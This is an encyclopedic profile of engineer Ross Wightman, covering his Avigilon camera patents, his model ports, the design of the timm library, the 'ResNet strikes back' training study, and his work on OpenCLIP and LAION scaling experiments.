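# Ross Wightman, engineer and creator of the timm image-model library

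## From engineering manager to independent model builder

Ross Wightman is a Vancouver engineer who created and still maintains timm (PyTorch Image Models). timm is an open-source library of image models, trained weights and training scripts for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks. Wightman ran software and firmware teams before he taught himself deep learning. He then built timm as an independent developer, and worked at the AI company Hugging Face from June 2022 until early 2026. Researchers and companies that need a model to interpret images start from weights he collected or trained instead of training one from scratch, so his work also reaches people who have never heard of timm.

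### What a pretrained image model is

A neural network for images is a long series of calculations that turns pixels into an output, such as the probability that a picture shows a beagle. It contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the network labelled pictures, measures how wrong the answers are and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough rounds, the network is useful, and its developers save the numbers as pretrained weights. If anyone may download and run them, they are open weights, whether or not the training data and code are public.

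The usual training set is ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the model's top-ranked class is correct. The standard test has 50,000 images, so a gain of a tenth of a percentage point means 50 more images classified correctly.

Hardly anyone needs exactly those 1,000 classes, but the network's image encoder, or backbone, is useful for other tasks. It turns an image into a list of numbers that other components use. A botanist who wants to tell leaf diseases apart can keep the encoder, replace the last layer with one for her own classes, and train the network further on a few thousand photographs. This further training, called fine-tuning, takes far less computation than training from scratch.

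A research group typically publishes a paper and sometimes also releases code and weights for the toolkit it uses. The weights are useless without the exact arithmetic they were trained with, so an engineer who wants to move the model into PyTorch has to write the network again, copy each block of weights into its new place, and run the copy on the test images to check whether it matches the original's score.

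That last check matters because most mistakes don't cause a crash. For example, TensorFlow, Google's toolkit, and PyTorch differ in how they pad the border of an image. When a small filter moves across the image in steps of two pixels, TensorFlow commonly adds a strip of zeros on one side only, while the usual PyTorch setting adds one on both. If an engineer overlooks this, the model still runs normally but scores somewhat worse. Wightman complained about "the whole TF same padding fun" in October 2022, in the change notes of *PyTorch Image Models*, the library's project description. Two months later he reported that some newly converted Google models had lost more accuracy than he expected, with a "possible detail missing", and he released the weights with that warning. Licences can also make it necessary to write new code, as with one Nvidia network whose weights he adapted but whose code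 he wrote from scratch.

### Surveillance cameras

Wightman came to model building from hardware. The Org's *Ross Wightman*, a third-party career profile, lists an honours degree in computer engineering from Simon Fraser University, jobs as a digital designer at Cogent ChipWare and a firmware and logic designer at QImaging, and then a job as director of software development at Avigilon, a Vancouver maker of surveillance cameras and video software. On X, Wightman describes himself as the former head of software and firmware engineering at a Canadian "unicorn" (a start-up valued at a billion dollars or more), which he does not name.

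Identifying the unicorn as Avigilon is therefore an inference, though a safe one. The Org lists the same man at Avigilon and later at Hugging Face, and a series of Avigilon patents names a Ross Wightman of Vancouver as an inventor. The company's size also fits. *Avigilon Overview*, by the video surveillance trade publication IPVM, counts it among the fastest-growing firms of the past decade and dates its sale to Motorola to March 2018.

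Martz, Wightman and Marlatt filed the first patent in the series, *Method, system and apparatus for image capture, analysis and transmission* (2014), in November 2008, and it was granted almost six years later. It addresses a practical problem with high-resolution surveillance cameras, which produce more data than networks can comfortably carry or screens can show. A later application in the same family, *Adaptive Video Streaming* (Martz, Wightman and Marlatt, 2021), describes the solution in detail.

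The camera takes over part of the work. It shrinks each frame, compares each pixel with the same pixel in a reference frame, such as the previous one, and sets a single bit wherever the difference exceeds a user-adjustable threshold. It sends the bits to the server along with the video. The server can then store, display or analyse only the regions that changed, or raise an alarm. Earlier recorders could also mark motion this way, but one that the inventors cite needed a direct cable to an analogue camera, while their system works across a network.

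The second half of the remedy limits what a guard's computer receives. The viewer's program sends the server the window size, the region of interest and a quality setting, and the server returns only the data for that region at a suitable resolution. The permitted resolutions are the camera's resolution divided by powers of four. At maximum quality, the server picks the smallest one that still fills the window. The high, medium and low settings divide that resolution by 4, 16 and 64 respectively. For a 16-megapixel camera, the steps are 16, 4, 1, 0.25 megapixels and so on. A window of 800 by 600 pixels has 0.48 megapixels, so maximum quality means 1 megapixel and high quality means 0.25.

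The system sets each video's frame rate by dividing the capacity of the link by the number of videos on it, then dividing that share by the average size of a frame. If four videos share 40 megabits per second and a frame takes 1 megabit, each video gets 10 frames per second. For a camera that records 30 frames per second, the system drops two of every three frames, at even intervals.

Wightman's work at Avigilon was product engineering, and the company used it. Avigilon (2019) listed eleven patents for Control Center, its video management software, and Wightman is an inventor on at least five of them. *Ross Wightman*, a page in Patent Leaderboard's index of inventors, shows that one of the five covers a security system with multiple server nodes. It also lists a related patent on distributed security systems from October 2019. The late dates are weak evidence of when he left the firm, because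 the first patent took so long to be granted.

### Kaggle and the early ports

The camera in the 2008 design does not use machine learning. It can detect movement near a gate but cannot tell whether a burglar or a branch caused it. Avigilon also sold self-learning video analytics, but it listed the patents for them separately, and none of Wightman's five patents is on that list.

He taught himself deep learning, and an important part of his practice came from Kaggle, a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction task and entrants compete for the best score on hidden test data. In image contests, entrants usually start with pretrained networks, and many average the predictions of several, so a wide choice of networks helps. In October 2020, Wightman wrote that timm had started as a "hodge podge" of models he had been using for Kaggle a few years before.

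One of his first public ports was of Dual Path Networks, a family of image classifiers whose inventors had released them for MXNet, another toolkit. On the PyTorch forum, in *A PyTorch Dual Path Network implementation with pretrained MXNet weight conversion*, he announced that his version ran with the original weights and got comparable validation results. He listed the results alongside those of models PyTorch users already knew, and added a simple example script because he had seen people ask for one. In *pytorch-dpn-pretrained*, published under his GitHub name, rwightman, he credits the original MXNet code and another programmer's PyTorch attempt he had used as a reference. He had also put the converted weights at a fixed address, so users could load a working model with one function call.

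On 25 January 2018, the developer Remi Cadene added Wightman's port of Dual Path Networks to his own collection of pretrained PyTorch models and thanked Wightman, according to the change log reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The port is still available. Hugging Face's *Model card for dpn131.mx_in1k* describes a network with 79.3 million weights, which the paper's authors trained on ImageNet-1k and Wightman ported.

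A year later, Wightman turned to PoseNet, a Google model that finds people in a picture and marks the positions of their joints. Google had released it in JavaScript to run in a web browser. He opened a repository for a Python version on 4 January 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms, and one for a PyTorch version a week later.

In his notes on the Python version, *posenet python*, Wightman reports that the neural network alone could handle 200 to 300 frames per second on a good graphics card. But separate code has to assemble the joints into individual people, and when he translated that code line by line from JavaScript, the overall speed fell to about 30 frames per second. He rewrote a few key functions to process whole arrays of numbers at once, which brought it back up to 90 to 110. The weights were the same throughout, but anyone who had run only the literal translation might well have blamed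 the model for the low speed.

The EfficientNet family, which Google introduced in 2019, took more of his time. These networks reach high accuracy with little computation, but Google's weights were for TensorFlow. By the end of October 2019 Wightman had ported so many variants that he described his repository as the only complete family of these models in PyTorch. One variant, CondConv, mixes a new set of filters for each image, whereas ordinary code applies the same filters to a whole batch. His workaround, which he called "group conv crazyness", used a grouped convolution to apply different filters to different parts of the input in one pass.

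In June 2020 he went beyond converting weights and trained EfficientDet, a related model that locates objects in a picture, from scratch. After numerous experiments, he reproduced the published training results for its two smallest versions on two to four modest graphics cards. He knew of no other PyTorch version that had done so. Converting weights shows that the copied network does the same arithmetic, while retraining also tests the training code and lets other people make new weights.

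### timm and its bills

Wightman opened the timm repository in 2019 with a tidied, cut-down version of the code he had been accumulating. Much of it began with other people, whom he credited. He based the training scripts on PyTorch's ImageNet examples, took some of the speed improvements from Nvidia, and drew models from PyTorch's image library, his own earlier ports and the collection of Cadene, who had already borrowed from him. Hugging Face's *timm documentation* still gives the paper and reference code behind each architecture.

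In February 2020 he published test results for 164 pretrained models. Besides the usual ImageNet images, he used ImageNetV2, a newly gathered test set for the same classes; ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings; and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool classifiers. Models that had seen more training data did well, which he called no surprise. Among the rest, the EfficientNets were competitive. The comparison was useful because he had tested every model the same way, whereas scores from separate papers come from different set-ups. By July he counted about 300 model definitions, 239 of them with ImageNet weights.

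Interest in timm grew quickly. GitHub users can "star" a project, roughly like bookmarking it, and timm went from 5,000 stars in October 2020 to 13,334 in September 2021. Stars measure attention and are a poor measure of how many people run the code, but growing to more than two and a half times as many in eleven months is a large increase for one man's repository.

Wightman's funding did not grow with timm's popularity. In September 2021, his GitHub Sponsors page (rwightman) listed 15 sponsors, about one for every 890 stars. He wrote, "I don't need funding to put bread on the table", but he did need computing power. The models he was working on took thousands of GPU-hours to train, tune and verify, and the electricity and cooling bills were significant. He asked organisations that benefited from his work to contribute, saying this would let him build more.

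So Wightman's independent work depended on his ability to go without a salary and on hardware from large companies. He thanks Nvidia for hardware support, along with Google's TPU Research Cloud, which gives researchers access to TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. He writes that the sponsors helped with "some of my costs". Few people seem likely to repeat the arrangement, since it required private means as well as skill.

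Wightman's notes from the spring of 2022 show how he used the donated Google chips. One large network from the TPU series reached 83.69% top-1 accuracy on images 224 pixels wide and 84.35% on images 288 pixels wide; larger test images often improve accuracy. He also experimented with vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and relate the patches to one another. Such a network normally bases its answer either on one extra "class token" or on the average of all the patches. Wightman trained one model that averaged the patches but still contained the token, which he noted was "by mistake". It scored 82.8%, and he published it anyway. He trained his other models on what he called, that July, "overheating GPUs".

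In February 2022, Pieter Abbeel, a robotics researcher at Berkeley, interviewed Wightman for The Robot Brains Podcast episode *Meet Ross Wightman, a prolific contributor to the AI/ML open source movement* (2022). In their notes, the producers call him "essentially self-taught" and say he works full-time building models that anyone may use for free. They list among the topics his belief in open source, with Kaggle, Hugging Face and the open research group EleutherAI as his examples, and his recent paper on retraining ResNet, an older network design. In April, fast.ai, known for its free deep-learning course, began to support timm models officially, in time for a new edition of the course.

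Wightman was one of several volunteers already contributing ports to Cadene's collection in 2018, so the notes are too generous when they also describe him as the first outsider to contribute meaningfully to AI research. He stood out for how long he kept at it and how much training and checking he did himself. On 22 June 2022 he announced that he had joined Hugging Face, where he would continue developing timm.

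## How timm works and what the ResNet study showed

By mid-2022 timm held hundreds of networks from many research groups, and one line of code could load any of them.

### From a name to a prediction

That line calls the function create_model with a model's name. timm keeps a registry that matches each name to a function that builds the network. According to Hugging Face's documentation, create_model looks up the right function and passes on any options, such as the number of classes. Another function, list_models, searches the registry by name.

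A full model name such as resnet50.a1_in1k identifies an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015. The tag "a1" stands for a training recipe and "in1k" for ImageNet-1k. The name resnet50.tv_in1k refers to the same network with older weights from PyTorch's image library. The a1 weights score 80.38% top-1 accuracy and the tv weights 76.13%, according to Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k*.

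If the user asks for pretrained weights, timm downloads them from the Hugging Face Hub, a website that hosts models. The weights file for *resnet50.a1_in1k* is 102 megabytes, because the network has about 25.6 million weights and each needs four bytes. timm copies the weights into the network and adapts them where the task differs. For greyscale X-rays, for example, it can convert the first layer from three colour channels to one.

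A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer turns them into 64 grids of 112 by 112 numbers. Later stages produce more and smaller grids: 256 of 56 by 56, then 512 of 28 by 28, 1,024 of 14 by 14 and finally 2,048 of 7 by 7. The final set of grids is the feature map, which holds 2,048 numbers for each of 49 regions of the picture. The network then averages each of these grids, which leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole image.

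The last layer, the classifier, combines those 2,048 numbers into 1,000 scores, one per class. A formula called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. In the example from Hugging Face's *Quickstart*, a smaller network gives a picture of a cat a 51% chance of being a tabby, 22% for a tiger cat and 18% for an Egyptian cat.

The botanist who wants to distinguish, say, five leaf diseases calls create_model with the same name and asks for five classes. timm replaces the old classifier, which has 2,049,000 weights, with a new one that has 10,245 (2,048 plus one offset for each class), and keeps the other 23.5 million weights. The new weights are random, so the five scores are meaningless until she fine-tunes the network on her photographs.

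To try another architecture, she only has to change the name. Research groups label and arrange their layers differently, but in timm the same command replaces the classifier of any model, and another returns its feature map. Maintaining his own versions of models takes a lot of work, but Wightman says he does it instead of using other people's so that he can add features like these. Programs that locate objects often need the intermediate grids as well, and the function that returns them has worked for every model only since October 2026, according to *PyTorch Image Models*.

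The library also includes scripts for training and testing, which Wightman says users can adapt to other datasets "with a little hacking". In October 2026 he added a script that tries many combinations of training settings and splits the runs across several graphics cards.

### Why a copied model can lose accuracy

The padding mismatch between TensorFlow and PyTorch is one of many ways a port can lose accuracy without crashing. Preparing images differently from the original is another. By default, timm shrinks a picture until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then crops a 224-pixel square from the centre. It then normalises each colour channel by subtracting a fixed average and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Some networks were trained with different settings, so timm saves the right ones with each set of weights, including the interpolation method for resizing.

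Crop size alone can change the score. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained a ResNet-50 ten times with the same recipe. The average score was 77.69% when they kept the middle 87.5% of the picture's width and 78.00% when they kept 95%.

Details of the architecture can reduce accuracy more. ResNet-50 has two common versions, and they differ in which of two neighbouring filters moves across the image two pixels at a time. Hugging Face's *ResNet-50 v1.5* gives the difference in accuracy as about half a percentage point. The step size doesn't change the number of weights, so weights from one version load into the other without an error.

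Anyone who wants to retrain a model, and not just run it, has to match the training code too. PyTorch's built-in RMSProp optimizer, which updates a model's weights during training, does not reproduce the results of TensorFlow's version, so Wightman wrote one that does. He also found a flaw in the original code for RandAugment, a method that distorts training images at random. Users set the strength of the distortion with a number, but for sharpness, 0 blurred the image strongly, 5 left it unchanged and 10 sharpened it strongly, so raising the setting from 0 to 5 weakened the distortion. In timm's version, a higher number always means a stronger distortion.

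Comparing ImageNet-1k scores catches many of these errors. But *Validation and Benchmark Results*, the guide to timm's result tables, warns that the ImageNet-1k test images are not a true test set, because developers also use them to choose between versions of their models. Besides ImageNetV2, the tables therefore include a test that uses the ImageNet-1k images with corrected labels, and ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 drawings and other renditions of 200 of the classes. Choosing among 200 classes is easier than choosing among 1,000, so timm calculates how far accuracy drops between ordinary photographs of those 200 classes and ImageNet-R. In October 2025 Wightman checked the tables again under several versions of PyTorch and timm.

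These tests miss errors that their images don't trigger. In July 2025 Wightman fixed a mix-up of horizontal and vertical coordinates in two families of models. It affected only non-square images, so the standard test, which uses square ones, could not have exposed it. Comparing the outputs number by number is a stricter check. The developers of LibreYOLO's *LibreResNet50-cls*, a repackaged copy of resnet50.a1_in1k, did this and found a difference of exactly zero. An exact match is realistic within PyTorch, but toolkits round differently, so a port from TensorFlow will usually match only approximately.

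In August 2026, Wightman released fixes for "a host of real but small" or rarely encountered bugs that AI agents had found.

### Loading files safely

A weights file can also contain malicious code. PyTorch has traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call almost any function on the computer. Someone who uploads a doctored file can therefore run commands on the machine of anyone who loads it.

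The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them. The Hub has resnet50.a1_in1k in both formats and lists the four components that the pickle version imports, all harmless parts for rebuilding arrays and dictionaries. But many older files exist only as pickle. On 23 March 2026, Wightman made PyTorch's restricted mode the default for all loading in timm. In this mode, PyTorch refuses anything outside a short list of permitted types. He added the type that timm's training script uses to save a run's settings, so people can still load their own checkpoints. He tightened pickle loading again in July.

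Restricted loading keeps a file from running code, but it can't detect weights deliberately trained to misclassify certain images. Users also have to trust the library itself. PyPI, the site where most people get Python packages, can show a verifiable record of where a package came from, but it has none for timm's November 2026 release.

### An old network, retrained

In 2021, many researchers still compared new designs with ResNet-50. They often took its score from older papers, although training methods had improved a great deal since 2015, so a new design trained with newer methods could look better than it was. Published scores for ResNet-50 ranged from 75.2% to 79.5%. Wightman and his two co-authors at Facebook AI wanted to know how much training alone could raise the score.

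Wightman and colleagues write accuracy as f(A, T, N), where A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the noise, which includes the luck of picking the best of many attempts. A paper that introduces a new architecture usually changes T as well as A. They kept A fixed and developed three recipes. In the table, an epoch is one pass through the training images, and a V100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip. They tested all three networks on images 224 pixels wide.

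| Recipe | Epochs | Width of training images | Hours on four V100s | ImageNet-1k | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 600 | 224 pixels | 110 | 80.4% | 68.7% |
| A2 | 300 | 224 pixels | 55 | 79.8% | 67.9% |
| A3 | 100 | 160 pixels | 15 | 78.1% | 66.1% |

PyTorch's standard weights scored 76.1%, so A1 classified about 2,150 more of the 50,000 test images correctly. Part of the gain comes from longer training, since the standard recipe ran for only 90 epochs. But A3, which used smaller images and processed little more than half as many pixels as the standard recipe, still scored two points higher.

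All three recipes alter the training images heavily, which makes it harder for the network to memorise them. They use random cropping, mirroring and RandAugment, along with Mixup, which blends two images, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image into another.

Training on blended images requires deciding what counts as the correct answer. For a picture that is 70% beagle and 30% tabby, the usual loss function, cross-entropy, has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, because it works with probabilities that sum to 1. Wightman and his co-authors used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, and set the target to 1 for both animals. They reasoned that a person could probably recognise both. With recipe A2, this gave an accuracy of 79.85%. Accuracy fell to 79.57% when they made the targets sum to 1, and the best run with ordinary cross-entropy reached 79.31%.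 They do not conclude that binary cross-entropy is better in itself, because part of the gain came from changing the targets.

Some techniques help only in long training. Stochastic depth, which skips randomly chosen layers during training, raised accuracy from 79.94% to 80.38% with the long A1 recipe but lowered it from 78.06% to 77.57% with the short A3 recipe. A researcher with a small budget therefore can't just stop A1 early.

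Two runs of the same recipe also differ, because the initial weights and the order of the images are random. The authors trained A2 with 100 random seeds. The scores averaged 79.72%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points, and ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%. The seed that scored best on ImageNet-1k did not score best on ImageNetV2, so the best result from several runs is partly luck. The authors note that their reference run of A2 scored 0.13 points above average. Ten runs of A1 averaged 80.24%, so 80.2% describes that recipe better than the headline figure of 80.4%. Both are well above the previous best of 79.5%.

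The most interesting experiment compares ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size. The authors tuned a recipe for each, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size, and then trained both networks with both recipes. These are the scores on ImageNet-1k:

| Network | Recipe A2, tuned for ResNet-50 | Recipe T2, tuned for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
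| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

ResNet-50 outperforms DeiT-S when both are trained with the A2 recipe, but DeiT-S does better when both use T2. The result of a comparison that uses one fixed recipe therefore depends on which network the recipe suits. Wightman and his co-authors would ideally train each architecture with its own best recipe, but they acknowledge that nobody has the time or computing power to find it.

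ResNet-50 leads DeiT-S by only 0.3 points with A2, and the reversal doesn't hold on ImageNetV2, where DeiT-S is ahead with both recipes. Architecture still matters, since DeiT-S, the transformer, wins by half a point when each network gets its own recipe.

The study's recipes don't suit every network. A1 raised the accuracy of ResNet-152, a deeper relative, from 78.3% to 82.0%. But ViT-B, a larger vision transformer, dropped from 81.8% with its original recipe to 80.4% with A1, and EfficientNet-B4 also did worse with A1.

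### What remains after fine-tuning

Most people who download a model want to fine-tune it, so a higher ImageNet score is useful to them only if the improvement carries over to other data. Wightman and his co-authors fine-tuned their networks on five other datasets. A1's 4.3-point lead over the standard PyTorch weights on ImageNet shrank to 0.7 on iNaturalist, a large collection of species photographs, and to 0.3 or less on the other four. A3 did worse than the standard weights on three of the five.

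In a GitHub thread titled *ResNet strikes back: And what about fine tuning?*, the user alexander-soare asked Wightman whether this weakened the paper's main point or whether fine-tuning needed its own optimised recipes. Wightman replied that the fine-tuning runs were a late "sanity check", done when his co-authors had computing time to spare. They had not searched extensively for good settings or adapted them to the different starting weights. He also saw little value in CIFAR, a collection of tiny images that supplied two of the five datasets, and wanted more datasets that were "small but real".

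In his reply, he explains why the test was limited but doesn't answer the objection. Every network scored about 98% on the flower dataset, so it is little help in comparing them. On iNaturalist, where there was more room to improve, A2 beat the standard weights by 1.8 points, a real gain but much smaller than a user would expect from the ImageNet scores.

Wightman also co-wrote *How to train your ViT?* (Steiner, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), which is more useful to someone choosing weights. The team trained more than 50,000 vision transformers while varying the data, computation, image augmentation and regularisation (techniques such as stochastic depth that discourage memorising). They found that the right augmentation and regularisation improved accuracy about as much as ten times more training data. With longer training as well, models trained on the public ImageNet-21k dataset (about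 14 million images) matched or beat earlier ones trained on Google's private set of 300 million. One mid-sized model reached 85.5% accuracy, compared with 84.2% for its counterpart trained on the private set.

This reduces the amount of data needed, but not the computation. When the researchers moved to the larger public dataset without training for longer, augmentation and regularisation made all but the largest models perform worse.

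Models trained on ImageNet-21k also did significantly better across 19 other tasks than models trained on ImageNet-1k with the same amount of computation, though the benefit was barely visible in their ImageNet-1k scores. Steiner and colleagues therefore advise users to start from weights trained on more data. In their tests on about 3,000 pet photographs, no amount of training from scratch came close to matching the results of fine-tuning pretrained weights, which also took far less computation. This is a strong argument for libraries like timm, which provide pretrained weights.

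### Small image models since 2021

The 80.4% score was a record for an unchanged ResNet-50 in 2021, and small models have improved since. The table gives selected scores from Hugging Face's *Changelog*, the model card and timm's release notes. All the models except the last were trained only on ImageNet-1k. The test images differ in width, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

| Model | Weights (millions) | Width of test images | Top-1 accuracy |
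|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt Zepto | 2.2 | 224 | 73.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 256 | 79.4% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 7.8 | 288 | 81.4% |
| MobileNetV4 Hybrid Medium | 11.1 | 448 | 83.4% |
| CSATv2 | 21 | 640 | 83.1% |
| ResNet-50, recipe A1 | 25.6 | 288 | 81.2% |
| ViT "mediumd", first trained on ImageNet-12k | 64.1 | 384 | 87.4% |

EfficientNet-B1 now slightly outscores the 2021 ResNet-50 with less than a third of the weights. Its design is unchanged, and the improvement comes from a 3,600-epoch training recipe that Wightman used in 2024. With the same recipe, MobileNetV1, a 2017 network for phones, reached 76.1% on images 256 pixels wide. PyTorch's standard ResNet-50 gets the same score on slightly smaller images, but it has six times as many weights. For ResNet-50-D, a close variant of ResNet-50, the gain over the A1 recipe was only 0.4 points for six times as many epochs, so better training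 seems unlikely to improve it much further.

In 2026 timm also gained the image encoders of several large AI models, including Gemma 4, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek-V4. The accuracy tables cover only models with an ImageNet-1k classifier, so they omit encoders without one.

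## The work with OpenCLIP and LAION

Some of the most accurate image encoders in timm were trained on captioned images before they were trained on class labels. They come from CLIP, a method OpenAI published in 2021 for training an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with their captions. OpenAI released the weights of its CLIP models but not the 400 million image-text pairs used to train them. Outsiders could therefore run the models, but they couldn't repeat the training, test the effect of changing one part of it, or inspect the data. Wightman was one of several dozen people who rebuilt CLIP as an open project.

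### How CLIP learns from captions

At each training step, the program takes a batch of N pictures with their captions. The image encoder turns each picture into a list of numbers, or vector, and the text encoder turns each caption into a vector with the same number of entries. The program scales every vector to length one, then calculates a similarity s, from −1 to 1, between every picture and every caption.

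Here is an invented batch of three. The correct pairs are on the diagonal.

| | "a beagle on a lawn" | "a tabby on a sofa" | "a red bicycle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the beagle | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the tabby | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The program divides each similarity by a number τ, the temperature, and applies softmax. CLIP learns τ during training, but suppose it is 0.1. The tabby's row then becomes 2, 3 and 0, and softmax gives the correct caption a probability of 0.71. The program does the same for each column to get the probability of each photo for a given caption. The beagle caption's column becomes 3, 2 and 1, so the correct photo gets 0.67.

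If pᵢ is the probability that picture i gives its own caption, and qᵢ the probability that caption i gives its own picture, then:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

qᵢ = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ)

Loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ (ln pᵢ + ln qᵢ)

The loss in the example is 0.23, compared with 1.10 for random guessing and 0 for perfect matching. Training adjusts both encoders to lower the loss, and the quickest way to do that here is to make their outputs for the tabby photo and the beagle caption less similar.

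Real batches are far larger. OpenAI used 32,768 pairs, so the model had to pick out each picture's caption from among 32,767 wrong ones, and the table had more than a billion entries.

To classify a picture, the user writes the classes as captions, such as "a photo of a beagle", and the program picks the caption most similar to the picture. Usually it averages several phrasings for each class. This is called zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. CLIP raised the best zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-1k from 11.5% to 76.2%, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022).

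The botanist could now write five captions and skip the fine-tuning, but she should test the result first. One large open CLIP model from 2022 recognised 93.5% of car models but only 42.8% of aircraft types. On microscope images of tissue with or without cancer, it scored 53.6%, where random guessing would score about 50%.

### Code, data and computing time

OpenCLIP is an open-source reproduction of CLIP, with training code and open weights. Its repository dates from 28 July 2021, according to Ecosyste.ms. The first three of its 13 listed authors are Gabriel Ilharco and Mitchell Wortsman, both of the University of Washington, and Wightman. As an early check, the team trained a model on the same 15 million images OpenAI had used in a smaller experiment. It reached 32.7% on ImageNet-1k, compared with 31.3% for OpenAI's model, according to the project description on PyPI.

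The code was of limited use without a dataset on the scale of OpenAI's. LAION, a non-profit group based in Germany, assembled one from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Web developers often attach a short description to an image for people who can't see it, and LAION used these descriptions as captions. Its programs detected the language of the captions, downloaded the images on about 300 cheap cloud machines, and discarded captions under five characters and image files under 5 kilobytes.

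The LAION team then ran each image-text pair through OpenAI's smallest vision-transformer CLIP model and dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. The remaining 5.85 billion pairs formed LAION-5B: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion with no clear language. LAION published links and captions, not the images.

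Schuhmann and colleagues filtered the open dataset with OpenAI's CLIP model, which was trained on a closed dataset, to keep captions that fitted their images. They acknowledge that the model's flaws and biases carried over to their dataset. They suspected that a larger CLIP model would have filtered better, but OpenAI hadn't released one when they began.

The public research centre in Jülich, Germany, donated computing time on JUWELS Booster, a supercomputer with 3,744 Nvidia A100 chips, and the start-up Stability AI donated time on its own cluster. Hugging Face and Stability AI sponsored the dataset.

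Wightman worked on both the code and the large training runs. He published an early release of OpenCLIP in April 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of open-clip-torch*. He was the top contributor in a November 2023 copy of the repository, with 158 commits (saved sets of changes), according to Ecosyste.ms. By 2025, the project had 507 commits from 60 people. Commits vary greatly in size, so his count is evidence of sustained work but not of his share of the code.

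According to the author statement in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* by Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), Wightman planned and ran experiments on both supercomputers, carried out full fine-tuning and helped write the paper. Jenia Jitsev of Jülich led the project, and Romain Beaumont pioneered the training of the two largest models. Cade Gordon of Berkeley reduced the memory that training needed. The full table of similarities takes up 4 gigabytes on every chip, so he had each chip calculate only the rows and columns for its own pairs. With 256 pairs per chip, this takes 64 megabytes and gives the same training result. Wightman is one of six equal first contributors to this paper, and also to the one on LAION-5B.

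He also trained CLIP models whose image encoder was ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows ideas from transformers. The largest reached 79.1% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet-1k. He repeated the last tenth of the training with different settings and got 79.3%, then averaged the weights of the two versions and got 79.4%, according to the project description copied by Ecosyste.ms.

To bring an OpenCLIP model into timm, Wightman drops the text encoder and keeps the image encoder. Hugging Face's *Model card for convnext_base.clip_laion2b_augreg_ft_in1k* describes an image encoder that he fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. In the scaling study, vision transformers from OpenCLIP scored between 82.6% and 88.5% after fine-tuning in timm. The best model had an intermediate round of fine-tuning on 12 million images in about 12,000 classes.

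### What more computation bought

Researchers already knew that language models improve predictably with more data and computation. Nobody outside the large companies could test this for CLIP, because no public dataset was big enough. Cherti and colleagues did 29 training runs. Their models had between 150 million and 1.37 billion weights, and the datasets had 80 million, 400 million or 2.3 billion image-text pairs. Each run used 3, 13 or 34 billion examples, counting repeats. They could do only one run for each of the two largest models.

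The training runs used 1.06 million GPU-hours, or about 120 years on a single chip, and 370 megawatt-hours of electricity. The best model, ViT-H/14, accounted for 230,000 of those GPU-hours. Training ResNet-50 with Wightman's A1 recipe had taken 440 GPU-hours on slower chips.

Training the larger models was also unstable. About halfway through, the loss spiked or the calculations produced invalid numbers. The team tried extra normalisation, restarts from earlier points and changes to the architecture, but none of these worked. Switching to bfloat16 helped, a number format that uses 16 bits like the old one but gives more of them to range and fewer to precision. Larger models tend to produce larger values, which probably explains why the old format failed.

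The paper summarises the results as power laws of the form E = βCᵅ, where E is the error rate, C is the total training computation, and β and α are fitted to the best models at each level of computation. If α is −0.11, ten times the computation multiplies the error rate by 10 to the power of −0.11, or 0.78, so the model makes 22% fewer errors. The table gives α and the resulting reduction in errors for OpenCLIP's models and for OpenAI's. In the retrieval tasks, the model must find the right picture for a caption.

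| Task | α, OpenCLIP | α, OpenAI | Fewer errors with 10 times the computation, OpenCLIP | The same, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k, zero-shot | −0.11 | −0.16 | 22% | 31% |
| Harder ImageNet variants, zero-shot | −0.13 | −0.24 | 26% | 42% |
| Retrieval, MS-COCO | −0.08 | −0.05 | 17% | 11% |
| Retrieval, Flickr30K | −0.19 | −0.10 | 35% | 21% |

OpenAI's models improve faster with scale at classification, and OpenCLIP's at retrieval. The architectures are the same and the training recipes are similar. The batch sizes differ, but in control runs batch size changed accuracy by only 0.2 to 0.5 points. The paper therefore suggests the training data as the likely cause. OpenAI may have collected pictures that resemble ImageNet's, while LAION chose pairs by how well image and text matched, which is close to what retrieval tests measure.

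The OpenAI slopes are weak evidence because they rest on three models, and nobody else can train more on the private data. A direct comparison is more convincing. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 75.5% on ImageNet-1k and 61.1% on MS-COCO retrieval, while the same architecture, trained on 400 million LAION pairs for the same number of examples, scored 73.1% and 68.4%. OpenAI's model was clearly better on ImageNet and the LAION model on retrieval, but the study didn't vary the data selection method, so it can't show which feature of the data is responsible.

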